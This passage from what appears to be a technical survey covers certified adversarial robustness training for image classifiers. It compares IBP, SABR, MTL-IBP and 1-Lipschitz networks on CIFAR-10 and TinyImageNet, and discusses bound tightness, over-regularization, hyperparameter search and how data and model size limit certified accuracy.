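The first term favors wide margins on all images and the second is the hinge loss, so a larger α puts more weight on classifying each image correctly by a margin of at least m. With all three losses, changing the settings moved the networks along a front between clean and robust accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore have low accuracy because of a default setting in its loss.

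They also trained on fractions of CIFAR-10 from 2% to 100%. Networks with a high τ needed more images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy, while those with a low τ generalized well but stopped improving early. A high τ is therefore riskier on a small dataset.

Before computing the class probabilities, Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score, then divides all the scores by a temperature T. Dividing by T is the same as multiplying by τ = 1/T, so raising the temperature has opposite effects in the two papers.

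With their settings of T = 0.75 and ξ = 2, and with only one rival class counted, the loss gives the correct class a probability of 50% when the score gap is 2. At a gap of 0.2, which is enough for a certificate at 36/255, the probability is only 8%. Their histogram of training images shows no gaps above 2, so almost no image reaches the margin set by the offset.

These values come from testing four temperatures, six offsets and four annealing strengths on one small network on CIFAR-100. Essentially the same values were then used for the other datasets and architectures. BRONet-L's curve therefore reflects settings that nobody has tuned for CIFAR-10, and better ones may exist.

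### Different margins for different images

Training with a single radius sets the same target margin for an easy image as for one near a class boundary. A 1-Lipschitz network can't give every image a wide margin, so further training on images that already have one is partly wasted. Training could instead use a separate radius for each image or, more simply, give less weight in the loss to images with wide margins.

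Logit annealing does the latter by multiplying each image's loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With β = 5, the image with a gap of 0.2 keeps 65% of its loss, and an image with a gap of 2 keeps 3%. On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues compared this with cross-entropy and with an older loss that adds a bonus for wide gaps on correctly labelled images. The median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the bonus and 0.284 with annealing. The bonus increased the variance of the radii by 37%, and annealing by 9%, so the bonus did more to widen margins that were already large.

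Annealing lowers certified accuracy at large radii. Raising β from 1 to 7 in a small network on CIFAR-100 increased clean accuracy from 48.63% to 49.02% but cut certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.19% to 16.05%. The certificates remain valid because the test radius is the same for every image, regardless of how the network was trained.

### A search over all the settings at once

Kaulen and colleagues tuned all the controls of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP together on CNN7, using the following procedure:

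1. For each method and benchmark, run an optimizer three times with different random seeds and 100 trials per run, for 300 trials in all. Each trial trains a network with new settings.
2. After each trial, fit a statistical model that predicts clean and certified accuracy from the settings. Use it to pick the settings that should extend the front most.
3. Estimate certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers, and exclude networks below a minimum for either accuracy (60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255).
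4. Merge the fronts from the three runs and drop near-duplicates. Run a complete verifier on the remaining networks.

The search covered the learning rate, the optimizer, the length of each training phase, regularization, the training radius and each method's own weights. The table shows three networks from each front, with clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Method | Highest clean | Middle | Highest certified |
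|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
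| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | – | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The four methods' highest certified accuracies range from 34.78% to 35.74% at 8/255 and from 55.99% to 64.61% at 2/255. At the smaller radii, SABR gives better clean accuracy and MTL-IBP gives better certified accuracy, though the differences on CIFAR-10 are very small.

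The amount of clean accuracy lost for each point of certified accuracy gained also varies along a front. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, moving from SABR's first network to its second lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raises certified accuracy by 4.1. Moving to the third lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4. A paper that reported only the third network, because it has the highest certified accuracy, would greatly overstate how much clean accuracy SABR gives up for certification.

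CROWN-IBP gained the most at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues report that it improved clean accuracy by nearly 6 points over the best published result, and their comparison with the original network shows gains of 5.3 points in clean accuracy and 5.9 in certified accuracy. The gain in clean accuracy is larger between two CROWN-IBP networks with the same certified accuracy, 57.11%. The one the search found has 77.69% clean accuracy, and the one from Mao and colleagues has 67.60%. Tuning may not explain all 10 points, since the search ran CROWN-IBP without a shortcut that Mao and colleagues used to reduce the computation needed for its bounds.

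SABR's middle network at 2/255 is also within 0.4 points of De Palma's distilled networks in both clean and certified accuracy. Better settings may therefore recover about as much clean accuracy as distillation from a teacher does, although the SABR result comes from a single run selected on the test images. Nobody seems to have combined distillation with a settings search of this size.

#### Which settings mattered most

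Kaulen and colleagues measured each setting's importance as the share of variation in predicted accuracy it explains. The weight on the bounds was among the most important settings for every method: κ for IBP and CROWN-IBP, the box size for SABR and α for MTL-IBP. The training and attack radii often came next. At 2/255, MTL-IBP also benefited from more warm-up epochs, in which the network trains only on clean images. The best networks in this study used four or five, compared with at most one in earlier work.

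Several of the selected values are at the edge of the search range. For MTL-IBP, α could vary from 0.001 to 0.5, and the search chose 0.001 on TinyImageNet and 0.5 for one network at 8/255. SABR's box size reached the same two limits. Wider ranges might therefore give better fronts.

Tuning a single parameter can come close to the results of a full search with much less compute. Kaulen and colleagues kept the published MTL-IBP settings and changed only α, using 20 values between 0.000001 and 1. At radius 8/255, the resulting accuracy–certification front was about as good as the full search's, but at 2/255 the full search did better in places. This shortcut works only if someone has already found good values for the other settings, which is rarely true of a new dataset.

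### Tuning for one accuracy, and tuning on the test set

Mao and colleagues tuned their CTBENCH networks with a grid search of up to 250 evaluations and, according to Kaulen and colleagues, optimized only certified accuracy. At 2/255, their SABR network has 0.8 points more certified accuracy and 1.4 points less clean accuracy than the original paper's network. Their STAPS network has 1.2 points more certified accuracy and 2.7 points less clean accuracy than its original. These are valid tradeoffs, but they don't show how accurate a certified network can be on clean images. SABR's middle network from the joint search is 4.1 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.5 points higher in certified accuracy than the CTBENCH version.

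Both studies chose settings using test-set results. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images held out for tuning, then evaluated the selected networks on the test set. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set dominated those tuned on held-out images for all four methods, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images.

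Part of that gap may come from holding out 20% of the images, which leaves 40,000 for training instead of 50,000. This would lower accuracy even with perfect tuning, unless the final networks were trained on all 50,000. Selection alone can still produce a sizeable bias. Kaulen and colleagues found that repeated runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. If 100 configurations were equally good and varied by that much, the top-scoring one would look about 1.25 points better than it is. When they retrained the selected networks with three seeds, some that had been on the front no longer were.

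### A procedure for a new system

The training radius should reflect the changes an attacker could realistically make in the application. The radii used in papers, such as 8/255, are conventions that may not suit a particular camera or attacker. If an attacker could change every colour value by up to 2 levels, the ℓ∞ radius is 2/255. If the attacker could change 100 values by 5 levels each, the ℓ2 radius is 5 × √100 / 255 = 50/255. When the realistic size is uncertain, candidate models should be compared at several radii, because the best model at one radius may not be the best at another.

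The front between accuracy and certification is best traced on validation images, leaving the test set unused until the end. A good start is to sweep the weight on the bounds, then training radii from 1 to 1.5 times the target. For a full search, Kaulen and colleagues found that 50 trials per seed usually gave a good approximation of the final front. Their 300 trials for MTL-IBP took 237 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,577 hours on TinyImageNet.

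Fast verifiers can rank the candidates during the search, but they are less reliable in some settings. At 8/255, their rankings of the networks on each front closely matched the complete verifier's (rank correlations of 0.84 to 1). For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33, so more networks should go through complete verification in that setting.

**Choose the point by the cost of each kind of error.** Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, a the cost of a mistake on an ordinary input and b the cost of a mistake under attack. If every uncertified image counts as a failure under attack, the expected cost per input is

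(1 − q) · a · (1 − clean accuracy) + q · b · (1 − certified accuracy)

Trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy is worthwhile when q · b times the gain in certified accuracy exceeds (1 − q) · a times the loss in clean accuracy.

Suppose both mistakes cost the same. The ordinary CNN7 on CIFAR-10 has 91.27% clean accuracy and, presumably, almost no certified accuracy. Comparing it with the three SABR networks at 2/255 gives these ranges:

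| Share of inputs attacked | Cheapest network | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| below 12% | ordinary CNN7 | 91.27 / about 0 |
| 12% to 22% | SABR, highest clean | 83.10 / 60.03 |
| 22% to 84% | SABR, middle | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| above 84% | SABR, highest certified | 79.90 / 64.49 |

If a mistake under attack is 100 times as harmful, the thresholds fall to about 0.14%, 0.28% and 5%. The middle network is then best for a wide range of plausible attack rates, and the network with the highest certified accuracy is worth using only under heavy attack.

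The formula is pessimistic because many uncertified images withstand attacks. Repeating the calculation with attack accuracy in place of certified accuracy gives an optimistic version. If the same network is better under both versions, the uncertainty about its true robustness doesn't affect the choice.

After choosing the settings, researchers should use them to train several new models on all the training images, and use the test set only to measure the average and spread of those models' results. The average will probably be lower than the published figures for the same method.

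## Finding and reducing over-regularization in networks trained on interval bounds

Training on interval bounds can lower clean accuracy more than is necessary for robustness or for the final verifier to certify the network. The IBP loss restricts a network's weights much as an explicit penalty would, and if the restriction is too strong, the network is over-regularized. Loosening it then raises both clean and certified accuracy, so it is worth checking for over-regularization before concluding that certification requires the lost accuracy.

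### How the IBP loss restricts a network

Intervals tend to widen from layer to layer. For a network with random weights, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated the average widening in each layer as

widening factor = (n / 2) · average of |w|

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and w is a weight. The 2 is there because ReLU removes half of the width on average. Under Xavier initialization, a common way to set the starting weights, the factor is √n / 4. A fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs therefore makes the intervals about 45 times as wide.

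Training can lower the IBP loss by shrinking the weights. Suppose the bounds for a ten-class network allow a wrong class to beat the right one by 5, which gives a loss of at least 5. Scaling the last layer to zero would make all the class scores equal and cut the loss to ln 10, about 2.3, but the network could no longer tell images apart.

Switching neurons off also lowers the loss. The example neuron from the introduction to IBP had a weighted sum between −0.2 and 0.4, so its output was between 0 and 0.4. Lowering its constant term from −0.7 to −1.1 shifts the sum to between −0.6 and 0, so the output is always 0. This narrows the bounds in later layers, but the neuron no longer carries any information about that image. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training favors such inactive neurons, especially when the training radius grows quickly.

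The signs of the weights also affect how tight the IBP bounds are. Suppose one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results, which gives 2x₁. If each input can move by up to ε in either direction, the output can move by up to 2ε. IBP gives 4ε because it adds the 2ε bounds on the two intermediate results without accounting for the x₂ terms canceling.

IBP bounds on a linear network are exact only if no such cancellation occurs. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that this condition greatly restricts two-layer networks without zero weights. Whether one input raises or lowers each output, and whether each input raises or lowers one output, together determine the signs of all the other effects. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. For example, one output can't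 add two inputs while another subtracts one from the other.

Zero weights avoid the problem by letting the first layer copy each input to its own neuron, so the second layer can both add and subtract inputs with exact bounds. This requires the first layer to be at least as wide as its input, which is one reason width helps.

### Bound tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues measure the restriction by tightness:

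τ = width of the exact output range / width of the IBP range

A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are very loose. In the example above, τ is 0.5. Halving all the weights narrows both ranges by the same factor, so τ doesn't change.

The exact range is hard to compute for a ReLU network, so the ratio is calculated for a vanishingly small box around an image, inside which no neuron switches on or off. For each output, the numerator is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient with respect to the pixels. The denominator comes from passing a vector of ones through the network, with the weights replaced by their absolute values, the constant terms removed and the neurons that are inactive for that image set to zero. On a small MNIST network, this approximation was within about 0.5% of the true ratio at radii up to 0.05 and within 2.2% at 0.1.

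Tightness is low before training. In a two-layer linear network with random weights and m hidden neurons, it is roughly √(π / 2m), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. It falls exponentially with depth and is at most about 0.0002 with six layers at least 500 neurons wide. Mao, Müller and colleagues also proved that, for linear networks and under strong assumptions, a small training step that reduces the part of the loss caused by the intervals can't reduce tightness.

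They then trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP, tightness rose with the radius to 0.98, and clean accuracy fell steeply. Adversarial training barely changed tightness. The restriction also reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), but increased it at radii of 0.01 (2.6/255) and above.

The table shows their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, with clean and then certified accuracy in percent. COLT, which doesn't use IBP, is a form of adversarial training that attacks a hidden layer within its bounds. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

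| Training | 2/255 | Tightness | 8/255 | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 81.2 / – | 0.001 | 69.3 / – | 0.007 |
| COLT | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.009 | 51.7 / 26.7 | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.033 | 51.4 / 27.9 | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.182 | 48.2 / 31.2 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.803 | 42.2 / 31.0 | 0.977 |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 2/255, IBP is 15.2 points behind IBP-R in clean accuracy and 10.7 points behind in certified accuracy, so its extra tightness improves neither. At 8/255, SABR has 3.2 points less clean accuracy than IBP-R but 3.3 points more certified accuracy, so the extra tightness does help certification. Mao and colleagues found the same difference between small and large radii in CTBENCH. At small radii, the networks with the best certified accuracy always had the lowest tightness. At large radii, networks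 with similar tightness could have very different certified accuracy.

Low IBP loss accompanies low clean accuracy even in networks trained without bounds. De Palma, Durand and colleagues found that the IBP loss of CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with five-step and ten-step attacks fell as the training radius grew. Clean accuracy also falls with the radius, from 88.67% at 2/255 to 78.71% at 8/255 in Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained CNN7s. A larger radius can cause both changes, so this is only a correlation. With a one-step attack prone to catastrophic overfitting, the IBP loss instead rose with the radius. Tightness is a better measure for comparing networks trained at different radii, because the IBP loss depends heavily on the radius at which it is evaluated.

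### Signs of over-regularization

Low clean accuracy on the training images is the most direct sign of over-regularization. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues strengthened the ℓ1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched. Their IBP network for 8/255 has 48.51% clean accuracy on test images, so if the match extends to clean accuracy, it also mislabels about half of its training images. The same architecture is far more accurate with ordinary training, so its size doesn't explain the low accuracy.

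A small gap between training and test accuracy is a sign of over-regularization only if both accuracies are low. A strong ℓ1 penalty also produces a small gap.

Attack accuracy very close to certified accuracy suggests that the network is easier to verify than it needs to be. The table gives CTBENCH's results for CNN7. The last column is attack accuracy minus certified accuracy, in percentage points.

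| Benchmark | Method | Clean | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
| | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 1.95 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 0.20 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 0.77 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 0.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 0.02 |
| | SABR | 30.58 | 20.96 | 0.20 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 0.76 |

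At 2/255, IBP has a smaller gap than MTL-IBP (0.11 points against 3.28) but much lower accuracy of both kinds. A small gap is a less useful sign of over-regularization at 8/255, where all three gaps are small. It also means little on MNIST at radius 0.1, where IBP has a gap of 0.01 points but 98.87% clean accuracy.

Inactive neurons are weaker evidence of over-regularization. Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons that an unmodified image activates. Even in an ordinary network on MNIST, this is only 43%. At radius 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS (which uses IBP for the first layers and attacks for the rest) activated fewer neurons than IBP but were more accurate. At radius 0.3, they activated more neurons than IBP. It is more useful to count the neurons that stay off for every training image, since these contribute to no prediction.

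Certified networks can also overfit, and Mao and colleagues often saw this strongly with published settings. Their main remedy was a stronger ℓ1 penalty, which would make an over-regularized network worse, so it is important to tell the two problems apart.

| Measurement | Over-regularization | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on training images | low | high |
| Training accuracy minus test accuracy | small | large |
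| Stronger ℓ1 penalty | lowers test accuracy | raises test accuracy |

Retraining with a smaller weight on the IBP loss term is the most informative test. If clean and certified accuracy both rise, the original network was over-regularized. If clean accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls, the two networks may be different points on the same tradeoff curve.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### Smaller boxes

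*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which uses a box around the attacked image. The box extends a fraction λ of the radius ε in each direction, or 3.2 brightness levels when ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.4. In this example, SABR first pulls the attacked image back to within 4.8 levels of the original so that the box stays inside the allowed region.

Mao, Müller and colleagues found that tightness depends mainly on the box size λε rather than on ε. On CNN7 at 2/255, shrinking the box raised both clean and certified accuracy until λ reached about 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. Kaulen and colleagues later ran a search and chose much smaller boxes at this radius, so the best size depends on the other settings. In CTBENCH at 2/255, SABR was 10.4 points higher than IBP in clean accuracy and 7.6 points higher in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it gained 4.2 points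 of clean accuracy and almost no certified accuracy.

The drawback is that SABR networks are harder to verify. They need branch and bound, while fast, incomplete verifiers can certify IBP-trained networks. The SABR loss can also be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. The certificates are still valid because the verifier checks the whole allowed region.

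#### Less weight on the IBP loss

Replacing pure IBP with MTL-IBP had an even larger effect in CTBENCH. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 11.3 points and certified accuracy by 8.4 at 2/255, and by 5.8 and 0.1 points at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points and certified accuracy by 7.9.

The right IBP weight, α, depends on the verifier. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argue that a less precise verifier needs a larger α. A system that has to certify each new image within milliseconds may therefore need a large α, which lowers clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues also found that the loss closest to the true worst case doesn't always give the best networks, so α should be chosen by the resulting accuracies.

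#### Wider layers

Mao, Müller and colleagues varied the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard. Certified accuracy on the training images kept rising as width increased, but by less each time, while tightness fell slowly. When they varied depth from 3 to 13 layers, certified training accuracy peaked at 7.

Gains on test images were mostly small. Doubling the width at radius 2/255 raised clean and certified accuracy by 0.7 and 0.4 points for SABR and by 0.1 and 0.3 points for IBP. Repeated runs of one configuration can vary by about as much, so a single comparison of this size is weak evidence. The gains for IBP-R were larger, at 2.0 and 1.2 points. The largest gains were in a small fully connected network on MNIST at radius 0.1, where widening the layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised clean accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31% and certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. Width rarely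 reduced certified accuracy in these tests, but it increases training and verification time.

#### Initialization, batch normalization and ramp-up

Shi and colleagues draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π) / n, which makes the widening factor exactly 1. This keeps the intervals from exploding but doesn't change their tightness, because tightness doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

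They also add batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a stable mean and variance, to every layer. This centres the intervals near zero, so fewer neurons are always off. Another penalty during the ramp-up keeps the bounds stable and balances active and inactive neurons. Mao and colleagues found that some implementations change the normalization statistics between the attack and the loss calculation, and they recommend setting them once per batch.

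These changes mostly shorten training. An earlier method used 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, including 900 of warm-up, while Shi and colleagues used 160. Their network beat the older CROWN-IBP network in both clean and certified accuracy at 8/255 but did worse in both at 2/255, so better initialization doesn't remove the restriction at small radii.

A longer ramp-up gives the network more time to tighten its bounds before they dominate the loss. It lengthens training but does not directly reduce certifiability. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that good initialization and normalization can make most of that time unnecessary, so they are worth trying first.

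### What convergence theory covers

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi et al., 2022) proves that if the radius is small enough and the network wide enough, IBP training reaches zero IBP error on the training set with high probability, meaning that IBP certifies every training image.

The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network with two classes. Only the first layer is trained, in infinitely small steps at a fixed radius. The largest radius the theorem allows shrinks at least as fast as 1 / (d^2.5 · n³), where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training images. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, d^2.5 · n³ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, so the guarantee applies only to radii far below those used in practice.

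Above the limit, extra width may not help. Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish handwritten twos from fives. At radius 0.04, the IBP error on the training images was still far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, training collapsed to random guessing, with errors near 50%.

The data don't make this failure inevitable, since CTBENCH's IBP-trained CNN7 certifies 98.26% of MNIST test images at radius 0.1, with all ten digits. That network is deeper, and its training ramped up the radius, whereas Wang and colleagues kept it fixed. They leave the effect of the ramp-up, larger radii and deeper networks to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover mixed losses or accuracy on new images, so we can't use it to predict how much clean accuracy a practical network will lose.

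## Deciding whether data or model size is the limit

Besides over-regularization, a certified network may be inaccurate because it has too few parameters or was trained on too few images or for too short a time. More images, a larger network and more epochs all cost money, and each improves accuracy little when something else is the limit. Researchers have disagreed about which factor limits the accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks, partly because they trained their networks in different ways.

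### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a problem in which one training example is enough for high clean accuracy but not for robustness. It has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and d features. Each feature has a mean of about +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other. Each feature also has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

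Suppose d = 3,072, σ = 4, and the averages are exactly +1 or −1. A learner can multiply its single example by that example's label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 3,072 features. A new example's score averages about 3,070 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 910, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

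An attacker who can change every feature by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise in the weights doesn't cancel in that sum, which is about 10,100. With ε = 0.3, the attack lowers the score by about 3,030, and accuracy falls to around 50%. A classifier using the true averages as weights would lose only 920 and remain almost perfectly accurate. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, which raises robust accuracy to about 99.8%.

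In general, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than another constant times ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing. A larger network or a better training method therefore can't make up for too few examples. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, √d is about 55, which suggests that robustness needs about 55 times as many examples as clean accuracy.

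The figure of 55 describes how the requirement grows with d and is not a forecast for CIFAR-10. The constants are unspecified and log d is about 8, so the proven minimum is much lower. The ε² factor also matters, because a single example is still enough in this problem when ε is below about 0.034.

The result assumes that the noise is independent across features and so large that one example is barely enough for clean accuracy. It also assumes that the learner knows nothing about the class averages in advance, and that the attacker can change every feature by an amount that doesn't shrink as d grows.

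Changing the distribution can remove the gap. In a second problem from the same paper, every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each feature to +1 or −1 first undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Rounding also greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. The colour values in CIFAR-10 take many intermediate levels, so rounding them would destroy information.

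Schmidt and colleagues also trained a wide residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack, so its failure to generalize was mostly in robustness.

### Features that are too small to certify

The amount of data needed can grow much faster than √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem in which it grows exponentially with the number of features. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary fixed rule assigns a label to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

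A classifier that reads the last feature has 100% clean accuracy. An attacker can set that feature to zero, and the label can then be predicted only from the rule. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51% over the possible rules. A classifier that applies the rule would be perfectly robust.

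Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same pattern in CIFAR-10, whose photographs don't follow arbitrary rules. They computed the principal components of the images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on images reduced to some of those directions. The table gives percentages, with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test | 1-Lipschitz, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz, certified on test images |
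|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| all | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Directions 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network labels 85% of test images correctly from them alone. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies 9%, no better than guessing, because images differ too little along these directions. Images differ enough along the first 16 directions for the network to certify its predictions, but what it learns from them transfers poorly to new images.

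The small features alone don't explain most of the lost clean accuracy. An ordinary network given only the first 512 directions still reaches 91%, 3 points below one given all of them. A robust network also has to use those directions in a way that leaves wide margins on new images, and learning to do this seems to require more examples.

### Whether 1-Lipschitz networks underfit

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), two of whom later helped build LipNeXt, argue in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that capacity is the limit because the best 1-Lipschitz networks underfit. Their example, LiResNet, stopped improving beyond about a dozen blocks of 512 channels, and at that size it still could not overfit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They suspect that each layer's Lipschitz bound is slightly loose and that the looseness multiplies with depth, which over-regularizes deep networks.

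They therefore added capacity at the end of the network, where fully connected layers need little computation. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, eight such layers raised certified accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4%, and sixteen raised it to 73.7%. Making the layers' weights orthogonal and adding shortcut connections raised the eight-layer version to 75.6%. A better procedure for generating extra training images then raised it to 78.1%.

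All of these networks, including the one at 70.0%, trained partly on generated images. When Hu and colleagues trained the enlarged network on real images alone, its certified accuracy was 69.2%, slightly below what the original network reached with generated images. The added capacity therefore helped little without the additional data.

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, also remarked that fitting the training data generally seemed harder than generalizing in these networks. They proved that 1-Lipschitz networks with the usual pair-sorting activation function can't represent a simple zigzag function of one input, whatever their size. Some limits on capacity therefore come from the activation function, and adding neurons doesn't remove them.

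A year later they tested directly whether such networks can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network, both 1-Lipschitz, with three changes to the usual recipe:

- The loss subtracted √2 from the correct class's score, which encourages gaps wide enough to certify a radius of 1.
- They left out data augmentation, the random crops and flips that normally vary the training images.
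- They trained for 3,000 epochs.

The fully connected network reached almost 100% certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, about seven times the usual test radius. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. Capacity was therefore sufficient to fit the 50,000 training images, but the networks generalized poorly.

The two findings are compatible. Robust fitting took many epochs, so a network that seems too small after a run of normal length may only need more training. Augmentation also makes fitting harder. With images reduced to the first 16 directions, certified training accuracy was 64% with augmentation and 97% without. Prach and Lampert limit their conclusion to the present amount of data and expect larger networks to help once the training set grows by a few orders of magnitude.

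The 1-Lipschitz design itself allows good generalization on unmodified images. One architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy, though with no certified accuracy. Changing only a setting in the loss gave the same architecture 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. No setting gave good results on both measures.

### What more images add

To measure the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, increasing the number of epochs in proportion to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. More computation on a fixed set of images helped much less, and the gains leveled off. After long training, the convolutional and fully connected networks performed almost equally, which is unusual for images.

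The rule of 5 points holds only in the middle of the curve. Extra data barely helps when there are very few images, as the first part of the CIFAR-100 curve shows. The curve flattens again on MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high.

Labeled photographs are often scarce, so many researchers generate more images with diffusion models. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) did this for four certified architectures in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. They used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Each epoch had 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated.

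The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 for LOT, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network, in two sizes.

| Network | Epochs | Real images only | With 5 million generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, small | 200 | 63.45 | 65.93 | 2.5 |
| LOT, small | 600 | 63.81 | 68.00 | 4.2 |
| LOT, large | 200 | 64.53 | 67.47 | 2.9 |
| LOT, large | 600 | 64.39 | 69.05 | 4.7 |

Tripling the training time changed certified accuracy by less than half a point on real images alone, but added 1.6 to 2.1 points when generated images were included. The larger network was better by 0.6 to 1.5 points in every comparison. For this architecture, data was the main limit, and longer training was worthwhile only with the extra images. The extra data also raised the large network's clean accuracy at 600 epochs from 76.62% to 81.42%, so it reduced the accuracy lost to certification rather than trading clean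 accuracy for certified accuracy.

SortNet is the leading ℓ∞ architecture at 8/255. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, and it raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 37.44% to 39.72% on real images. With generated images, SortNet did slightly better without dropout, reaching up to 41.78%, so the generated images were preventing overfitting in place of dropout. Its clean accuracy stayed near 55%.

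Altstidl and colleagues conclude that the gap between training and test accuracy before adding any generated images predicts well how much the images will help. Measuring this gap takes little compute, so it can be used to test whether generating images is likely to help before doing so.

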